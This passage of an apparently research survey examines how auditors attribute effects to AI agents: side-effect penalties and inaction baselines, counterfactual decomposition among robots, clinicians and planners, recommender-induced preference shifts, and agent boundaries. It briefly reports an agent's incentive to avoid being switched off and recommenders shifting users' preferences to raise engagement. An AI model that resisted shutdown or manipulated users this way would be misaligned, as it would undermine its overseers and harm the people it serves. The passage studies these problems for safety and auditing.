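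The cancellation requires every rollout to end at the same time and every effect to keep its sign. Penalties usually drop the sign, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem this causes. An agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes this, so the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but does not cancel that penalty, and it takes time, so the agent leaves the door open.

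With signed effects, closing the door would cancel opening it. But adding up signed effects is equivalent to comparing with inaction from the start, which also rewards the agent for putting the other vase back on the belt. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline despite this. It suggests rewarding every state in which the task is complete, such as every moment the vase is intact, so that the agent no longer gains by undoing the task.

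In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that many tasks have no such finished state. A large enough reward could also outweigh the penalty for later side effects, and an agent that keeps earning that reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider the problem unsolved. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the agent may undo recent effects, such as an open door, but not old ones that people may now rely on.

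Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after the action being assessed. As Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent could then jump but not prepare its landing. If a robot jumps safely over a puddle, an audit would attribute a fall that never happened to the jump, and the prevention of that fall to the landing. The total effect would be right, but the effects attributed to single actions would be misleading.

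### How model error grows along a rollout

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the null action. A learned model has errors, and they compound over a rollout because each prediction is the input to the next. Suppose a model of the doubling system multiplies x by 2.1 instead of 2. Starting from x = 1, its null-action prediction is 5% too high after one step and 63% too high after ten (1,668 instead of 1,024).

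A constant error can be less harmful than a wrong multiplier. If the model doubles correctly but adds 0.1 at every step, its null-action rollout ends about 102 too high. An auditor who subtracts that rollout from the observed final state will understate the agent's effect by the same amount. If the auditor instead uses the model to predict both futures, with and without the agent's actions, the extra amounts cancel and the estimated effect is exact. This cancellation requires the system to be linear, and it doesn't correct a wrong multiplier.

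The auditor also has to choose how far to roll out. A short rollout misses late effects, as Naiff and Goel note, while a long one lets errors grow. The 2018 method gives later steps less weight, which limits the influence of distant errors but also discounts late harm.

### A visitor who breaks the vase one day in ten

The cancellation of intermediate states assumed a deterministic environment. The 2020 paper also considers a room where a person comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person from doing this, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the person doesn't.

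The average outcome is a poor baseline here. Suppose a broken vase has the value 1 and an intact one 0, and the vase has a 10% chance of breaking if the agent does nothing, so the average under inaction is 0.1. If the penalty is the distance from that baseline, it is 0.1 for an intact vase and 0.9 for a broken one, even though both outcomes could have happened without the agent.

| What happens | Penalty against the average | Penalty against the same day without the agent |
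|---|---|---|
| Visitor breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0 |
| Visitor comes, agent stops them | 0.1 | 1 |
| No visitor, vase stays intact | 0.1 | 0 |
| No visitor, agent breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent does better against an average baseline if it stops the visitor. The paper therefore proposes fixing the environment's random seed, so that the baseline includes a visitor only if one was coming anyway. It adds that nobody knows how to do this outside a simulator. An auditor faces the problem of the unknown disturbance, described in the previous section.

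Lindner and colleagues instead favour comparing the probability of each outcome with and without the agent, averaged over outside disturbances, as Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement may eventually change the weather, so almost every action has a large effect when compared with one specific alternative future, and an agent penalised for such effects might do nothing. In the vase example, averaging would penalise an agent that always stops the visitor, since the probability of a broken vase would fall from 10% to zero.

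Comparing probabilities can miss effects that cancel on average, though. Suppose the agent always stops the visitor but breaks the vase itself on one in nine of the other days. The vase still breaks on 10% of days, so this measure shows no effect, even though the agent changed the outcome on 20% of days.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) try to learn the comparison with fixed randomness. They train "counterfactual world models", which take an observed transition and predict what a different action would have led to under the same randomness. One version learns from pairs of outcomes that share their random disturbances. For environments that can't supply such pairs, another version starts from an ordinary diffusion world model, which turns random noise into a next state. This version works out which noise would have produced the observed next state, then generates again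 from that noise with the other action.

Kim and colleagues motivate this approach partly by pointing out that errors compound in imagined trajectories. The observed transition already shows what the visitor did, so the model only has to predict what the agent would have changed. They found that these models were easier to learn than ordinary world models, and led to better policies, when the environment was harder to predict than the action's effect.

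They use the predictions to train policies, not to penalise side effects. Kim and colleagues point out that any causal mechanism that matches the transition probabilities is good enough for training. An auditor, however, needs the mechanism that produced the event under investigation. Their theorem for the diffusion version guarantees exact counterfactuals for some mechanism consistent with the environment, which may not be the one the auditor needs.

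### When inaction is missing from the data or isn't neutral

In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the baseline from the agent's own experience of null actions. Where the agent had never tried one, they assumed the state would stay the same. On their grid worlds, this estimate worked about as well as an exact model. When a neural network estimated how well the agent could complete future tasks, adding the baseline reduced the agent's interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

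But these agents explored at random during training, so they had many chances to do nothing. An auditor working from a deployed agent's log may find few pauses or none. If the auditor then assumes that nothing would have changed without the agent, they will blame it for the whole slide of a block on a tilted table. A neural network may badly mispredict the result of such a rare action. Rollouts make this worse because, although a model can chain single pauses together, long inactivity may lead to states that the log doesn't contain.

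The null action can be a bad reference even when the model predicts its outcome perfectly. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. According to the 2018 paper, a stepwise penalty would therefore ignore coffee that the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the comparison when the car was parked avoids this, unless the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving at speed.

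Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and they consider designing one for tasks like driving an open problem. The 2020 paper describes it as the default course of events, good or bad, used to filter out outcomes the agent didn't cause. On that view, a crash is an acceptable baseline if it is what would happen by default. But a moving car would crash by default only because someone set it moving, and in an audit that may have been the agent.

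The baseline could instead be a policy that follows the road, though the 2018 paper notes that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand control to a human at any step. The proposal uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands over control as its reference. For a car with a capable driver, this seems a more sensible comparison than letting go of the wheel, but it requires a model of the driver.

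*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a side-effect penalty in a setting where inaction can leave someone in danger. The agent crosses a grid containing water vats, which it can smash, and a person may be trapped inside one. The penalty uses value functions for random rewards, and the agent learns these functions from its own experience rather than from a transition model. In the simplest grid without a person, the penalty raised the share of intact vats from 4% to over 99%. In the version with a trapped person, it cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. Without the penalty, the agent had smashed the vat only because it was in the way. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation brought the rescue rate back to 99.8%.

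An auditor who measured the agent's effects against inaction would find that leaving the person in the vat had no effect, as with the agent beside the bomb.

### People who respond to the agent's policy

All of these baselines change the agent's actions and let everything else follow from the transition model, but people can also respond to what they expect an agent to do. Suppose delivery robots in a town never give way, and pedestrians have learned to avoid one crossing. If a robot stops there today, the crossing stays empty because nobody knows it has stopped. The one-step action part is zero, even though the robots' policy emptied the crossing. To measure that effect, we have to compare policies over enough time for people to learn about the change.

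Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline was a world where nobody had switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from a baseline where the agent takes only null actions, since an agent can have effects just by being present. For example, a parked police robot might slow down traffic.

People are likely to respond this way to recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos they see. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tests in an online experiment whether people choose what to click with future recommendations in mind. For example, someone might skip an enjoyable video to avoid getting more like it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. If users behave like this, replacing one recommendation in the log doesn't show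 what they would have done with a different recommender.

### Auditing a recommender system

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare whole policies in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict, before deploying a recommender, how its users' preferences would change and how much of that change would have happened without it.

A recommender can't easily do nothing, because it has to show users something. Carroll and colleagues would ideally define "natural" change as what would happen to people who could see and process all available content. Nobody has data on such people, so they use a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the recommender's choices, but the platform still chooses what is in the catalogue. If nine out of ten videos in the catalogue are about football, random recommendations are mostly about football,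 and the change this causes in users counts as natural.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to that direction. Users shifted towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy, so they responded to expected recommendations as well as current ones. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users there.

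The audit used only the items on offer and the users' choices, which a real platform would have. Carroll and colleagues recorded 10,000 histories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders, and trained a neural network on three quarters of them to estimate a user's current preferences from the history so far. An assumed formula turns those preferences into a probability for each choice, and training adjusts the network to make the observed choices likely. To test a new recommender, a program draws the recommender's next recommendations, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats. This is a rollout with random recommendations in place of null actions.

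On unseen histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the users' true dynamics. It also reproduced the population's drift under random recommendations fairly well.

Carroll and colleagues then compared engagement with the same items under two sets of preferences, the ones users actually developed and their natural ones. A large gap means people liked the items mainly because the recommender had changed their preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 under actual preferences and −1.09 under natural ones, a gap of 8.58. A short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, had a gap of 3.70. Another long-term recommender, also trained to score well under users' natural and initial preferences, had a gap of 0.71 and engagement of 5.28.

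Those figures use the true user dynamics. The learned model gave different gaps, which follow from the paper's reported scores:

| Long-term recommender | True gap | Gap according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the simulated users | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| With safeguards, trained on the simulated users | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Engagement only, trained on the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
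| With safeguards, trained on the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model correctly identified which recommenders changed people more than the safeguarded ones did. Carroll and colleagues emphasise this ranking, which would be enough to choose between the two designs. The audit did much worse as a measure of responsibility. It underestimated the first recommender's gap by more than half and doubled that of its safeguarded counterpart, so a twelvefold difference appeared little more than twofold.

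The simulation also favoured the method. The formula for users' choices was correct in these tests, although a wrong formula did only limited damage in a separate one. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to have more complicated dynamics than simulated ones, and nobody can check estimates of a real user's natural preferences against the truth. The training histories came from several recommenders, and a platform that had always used one would lack that variation.

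A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), questions whether natural change is a good standard even when an auditor can measure it perfectly. It defines influence as any difference between how a person's preferences evolve under the system's policy and how they would evolve under a policy of null actions. It also examines the objective of serving people's natural preferences.

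One of its examples is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so a system that serves his natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Serving natural preferences therefore doesn't prevent harmful influence.

Forbidding all influence is too strict. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfied this rule was to do nothing, and the rule would also exclude the influence of a good teacher or therapist. The paper proposes allowing influence if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to that of inaction. This permits some beneficial influence, but if the versions disagree enough, inaction is again the only option.

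## An outcome reached over many steps by several agents: dividing responsibility

When several agents act in turn, changing one early action also changes what the others do afterwards. An auditor may want to know how much of the change in the outcome came from those reactions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this.

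Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 4 litres. Robot A adds 1 litre. Robot B then adds 3 litres if the level is below 8 and nothing otherwise, so the tank ends at 8. If A had added 5 litres, B would have added nothing and the tank would have ended at 9. The total counterfactual effect of A's alternative action is therefore 9 − 8 = 1 litre. In a random environment, the effect is the average counterfactual outcome, given everything that happened in the episode, minus the observed outcome.

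To separate B's reaction from the rest, we need the mixed cases too:

| A adds | B adds | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 (what happened) |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 (2 litres spill) |
| 5 | 0 | 9 |

The total agent-specific effect keeps A's real action but gives every later action the value it would have had in the alternative world. Here it is 5 − 8 = −3 litres. The rest, 9 − 5 = 4 litres, is the part that passes through the state. Triantafyllou and colleagues define this part with the opposite sign, as the "reverse state-specific effect", so their formula is

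total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect,

or 1 = −3 − (−4).

A more obvious way to measure the state's part is to change A's action while holding B's fixed. This gives 10 − 8 = 2 litres, but adding B's −3 gives −1 instead of the total of 1. The gap is an interaction caused by the spill, as in the earlier example of the overflowing tank. The formula counts the agents' reactions first, which puts the whole interaction in the state's part. Counting them last also gives a total of 1, but the state's part is then 2 litres and B's reaction contributes −1. The transition model provides no reason to prefer either order.

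### Sharing out the two parts

Later actions may belong to several agents, including the one whose first action we changed. To divide the agents' part among them, Triantafyllou and colleagues use a quantity from their earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023). For any group of agents, it measures what would have happened if the group's members had switched to their alternative later actions while everyone else repeated their recorded ones. The effects of separate groups generally don't sum to their combined effect, so the 2024 method uses each agent's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the agents could join the group.

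The method divides the state's part among the time steps. For each step, it measures how much our uncertainty about this part (its variance) would fall if we learned that step's random disturbances, and it assigns the step a share in proportion to that fall.

These shares show where the uncertainty arises, which may not be where the harm occurs. Suppose an alternative action would certainly have caused 100 units of harm at one step and either 5 or 15, with equal probability, at a later one. Only the later harm is uncertain, so the later step is assigned the whole average harm of 110. In the tank example nothing is uncertain, and the method leaves the state's part undivided. The shares are better suited to helping an auditor choose which counterfactual states to determine more precisely than to locating harm.

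### Two robots and a planner

In the first experiment, two robots carried objects across a grid while a language-model planner gave them instructions. Coloured cells gave random penalties, which were much lower if the robot carried an object of the same colour. In the recorded episode, both robots took pink objects to a pink destination. Triantafyllou and colleagues then made the second robot pick up a green object instead, and the planner responded by sending it to the green destination.

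In one sampled counterfactual, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0. The green object was worth 30 less, but the second robot paid 45 less in penalties. The paper plots the parts of the effect for discounted rewards. The undiscounted penalties in that sample follow from its table of rewards:

| Object carried | Route | Second robot's penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink | 100 (what happened) |
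| Pink | Green | 190 |
| Green | Pink | 280 |
| Green | Green | 55 |

By the published formula, the later actions added 90 to the penalties and the state's part removed 135. In the other order, the state's part added 180 and the later actions removed 225. The total saving is 45 either way, but the order determines which part appears to have helped, and the paper presents only one order.

The Shapley values attributed all of the agents' part to the second robot. The first robot got no share because it didn't react. The planner did react, but it also got no share because its instructions can move things on the grid only through a robot. When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the robot's choice, the total effect was the same, and all of it was attributed to the second robot's later behaviour.

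These shares describe which agents carried an effect to the outcome. An agent that works only by giving orders will always get zero, so an auditor shouldn't conclude from the planner's zero that it was blameless. Its responsibility is reflected in the total effect of its orders.

### An AI and a clinician treating sepsis

The second experiment used a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI recommended one of eight treatments and a clinician either accepted it or chose another. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital sooner.

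One failed episode would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 37.4 percentage points of this chance came through the later actions of the AI and the clinician, and 44.6 through the patient's state. Most of the uncertainty about the state's contribution came from the patient's condition at step 13.

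Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's reactions should not be blamed for them. In this case, that would leave the clinician with 73.5% of the blame for the action, assuming the clinician could have foreseen everything else, including the patient's response.

They repeated the analysis on 600 failed episodes, keeping the 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects of the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, which is why the method needs a rule like the Shapley value. As the clinician's trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share of the agents' part fell to zero and the AI's rose to 100%, as it should, because a clinician who never overrides the AI has no later influence. They kept only unusually decisive actions, so the average shares may not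 hold for ordinary ones.

The researchers knew more about the grid world than about the sepsis task. In the grid world, they had designed the penalties and could calculate the exact effects, which lay within the standard errors of their estimates. In the sepsis task, they had trained both policies but didn't know the mechanism behind the patient's random changes. They assumed "noise monotonicity", the earlier rule that an outcome keeps its percentile, so they had to choose an order for the patient's possible conditions. Five other random orders led to similar conclusions.

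That robustness may not carry over to other tasks. In the 2023 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues tested wrong orders on a navigation task whose mechanism they knew, and some caused large errors. Reversing the correct order caused only small errors. In theory it should cause none, because a reversed order still matches the same outcomes with each other.

### When a backup plan hides a cause

We can also ask which actions were critical to an outcome, instead of measuring effects. Philosophers call this "actual causation". *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which the answers differ. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim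 dies.

If we change only the first poisoning, the assassin uses the second opportunity and the victim still dies. The total counterfactual effect is therefore zero, and both parts in the 2024 formula are also zero because a second dose makes no difference to water that is already poisoned. If we instead count the later action last, removing the first dose would save the victim, and the assassin's reaction would then kill them.

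A widely used definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl lets us hold some other actions fixed as they happened while we change the one in question. The assassin did nothing at the second opportunity. If we hold that fixed and remove the first dose, the victim survives, so the first poisoning is a cause.

The same definition gives a stranger result in another of the paper's examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. But if we keep the poison in the wine fixed, moving the antidote to the wine saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death.

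The 2022 paper proposes a definition that excludes this. It starts with a smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when taking it; otherwise it is a background condition. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's action is enough by itself, so no smallest set includes the bodyguard's action.

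| | Assassin's first poisoning | Bodyguard's choice of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Total counterfactual effect | 0 | 0 |
| Halpern and Pearl | Cause | Cause |
| 2022 definition | Cause | Not a cause |

The 2022 definition seems the most sensible of the three here. An auditor who measured only the effect of single actions would clear any agent that had a backup plan, including a program that retries until it succeeds. Changing both of the assassin's opportunities at once would reveal the effect, but the auditor has to think of doing that.

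One existing method calculates an agent's degree of responsibility by dividing the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the number of all actions in the cause and its background conditions. By this method, the assassin's responsibility is 1/2, but it would have been 1 without a plan to try again. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own background actions, so the assassin's responsibility is 1 either way.

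This approach also needs more knowledge than an auditor usually has. The 2022 paper assumed that the policies and every random disturbance were known. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) didn't assume that the disturbances were known, and instead averaged over those that fitted the record. In its card games, the result could stay far from the ideal answer even with unlimited computing time, because the record didn't contain enough information about the disturbances.

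### How an episode loses its hold on the counterfactual

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) show in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that a counterfactual can turn into an ordinary forecast partway through an episode. They study the Gumbel-max models described earlier, where each possible next state has its own random number.

Suppose a robot on ice aims for a square and is equally likely to land on it or on either neighbour. In the record, it aims for square 10 and slips left to 9. This is evidence about the random numbers of squares 9, 10 and 11, the only ones it could have reached. If the counterfactual robot is further along by then and aims for 13, it can land only on 12, 13 or 14. The record contains no information about those squares' random numbers, so each square still has a probability of one third, as it would in an ordinary forecast made without the record.

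Kazemi and colleagues prove in general that if the observed and counterfactual situations have no possible next states in common, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary ones. The two paths tend to drift apart as different actions accumulate, so the observed episode's influence on the counterfactual tends to fade. It can return if the paths come close again.

Even when the possible squares overlap, the influence may not be sensible, because seeing the robot slip left can make another left slip less likely. If the counterfactual robot aims for 12, it could land on square 11, which was also possible in the record. The recorded robot landed on 9 instead, so square 11's random number is probably lower than usual. This lowers the chance of the counterfactual robot landing on 11, which would be a slip to the left, from 33% to 20%.

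With additive noise, the slip is −1 wherever the robot is, so the robot lands on 11 when it aims for 12 and on 12 when it aims for 13. Noise monotonicity, with squares ordered from left to right, gives the same answer. The fading therefore comes from the Gumbel-max model. If a gust of wind caused the slip, additive noise is probably the better description, but if each square has its own patch of ice, there is no reason for the slip to carry over.

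Kazemi and colleagues use their result to find better policies that stay connected to the record. Their algorithm removes actions that lead to states without the required overlap or, in a looser version, requires the overlap only once within a given number of steps. In their experiments, it found policies that were optimal or nearly so under these limits. This suits someone who wants advice tailored to one patient. An auditor usually has a particular alternative action in mind and can't replace it with one whose consequences stay closer to the record, but can still report the steps at which the counterfactual was only a forecast.

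### Where the agent ends

With software, it can be unclear which programs count as part of the agent. Suppose an AI assistant deletes 20 files, a helper program that it started yesterday deletes 100, and the operating system's routine clean-up deletes 5. If the helper is part of the agent, doing nothing means that neither the assistant nor the helper deletes anything, so the action part is 120 files. If the helper is part of the environment, it still deletes its 100 files when the assistant does nothing, so the action part is 20 files and the environment part is 105.

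Let f(a, h, e) be the outcome when the assistant does a, the helper does h and everything else does e. Moving the helper into the environment transfers

f(a0, h, e) − f(a0, h0, e)

from the action part to the environment part, where h0 is the helper's null action. The same happens with a tool that is still running, or with a note in a memory store that another program acts on today.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) formalises such boundaries. A Cartesian frame has a set A of the agent's options, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives the resulting world for every pair. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. With the helper inside the agent, each row is a pair (a, h) and each column is an e. "Externalising" the helper makes each row an a and each column a pair (h, e), and "internalising"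 reverses this. Each combination of a, h and e still leads to the same world, so no observation can show which frame is right.

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the division between agent and environment as a way of "conceptually carving up the world", not as a basic feature of it. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes a boundary, which sorts objects into inside and outside, from a frame, which factors the possible states of the world. Every boundary can be rewritten as a frame, but some frames don't correspond to any boundary.

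The main objection to using the theory in an audit is that it can translate between frames but gives no criterion for choosing one. A company could externalise every harmful component and still have a valid frame. The 2021 paper also leaves probabilities over environments for future work, so the framework can't yet express an average effect.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. To test whether the helper is an agent, we could, for example, make deletion slow the computer down instead of freeing space. A fixed script would keep deleting, but a system trained to keep the computer fast would learn to stop if we retrained it under the new conditions.

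The last condition is a problem because many deployed systems no longer learn. A trained network with fixed weights may behave just like the script, so the result depends on whether we count its training process as part of the system. An auditor with only a log also can't run the experiment. And even if the helper isn't an agent, someone still has to decide whether to attribute its 100 deletions to the assistant that started it.

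Starting the comparison earlier can make the boundary less important. If the assistant had done nothing since yesterday, the helper would never have run, so the difference is 120 files under either boundary. This inaction baseline has the problems described in the previous section, and it requires a record or model that goes back far enough. It also wouldn't work if someone else had started the helper.

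### What an audit report should disclose

The following list is a conclusion from the cases discussed so far, not a standard that any of these researchers propose. Someone checking an attribution needs to know:

| Choice | What to state | A case where it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which tools, memory stores and helper programs count as the agent | The assistant deleted 20 files or 120 |
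| Reference behaviour | What the agent is compared with, from what moment, and how often the data contain it | The river moved the boat 4 metres or 5 |
| Combination operator | How the parts combine, and in what order | The agent's salt counted as 4 kilograms or 2 |
| Noise model | Which disturbances stay the same in the counterfactual, and why | The boat's motor contributed 3 metres or 7 |

The auditor should also report the range of answers under other reasonable choices. Changing one choice at a time shows which matters most but can miss combinations that change the answer more, so the auditor should try some of those too. If a choice follows from the purpose of the audit, as with the discharge permit for the salt, the auditor can explain this in the report and leave out the alternatives.

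In such a report on the tank with two robots, we could write that A's alternative action would have raised the final level by 1 litre, and that B's reaction would have lowered it by 1 to 3 litres, depending on the order in which we count the effects.
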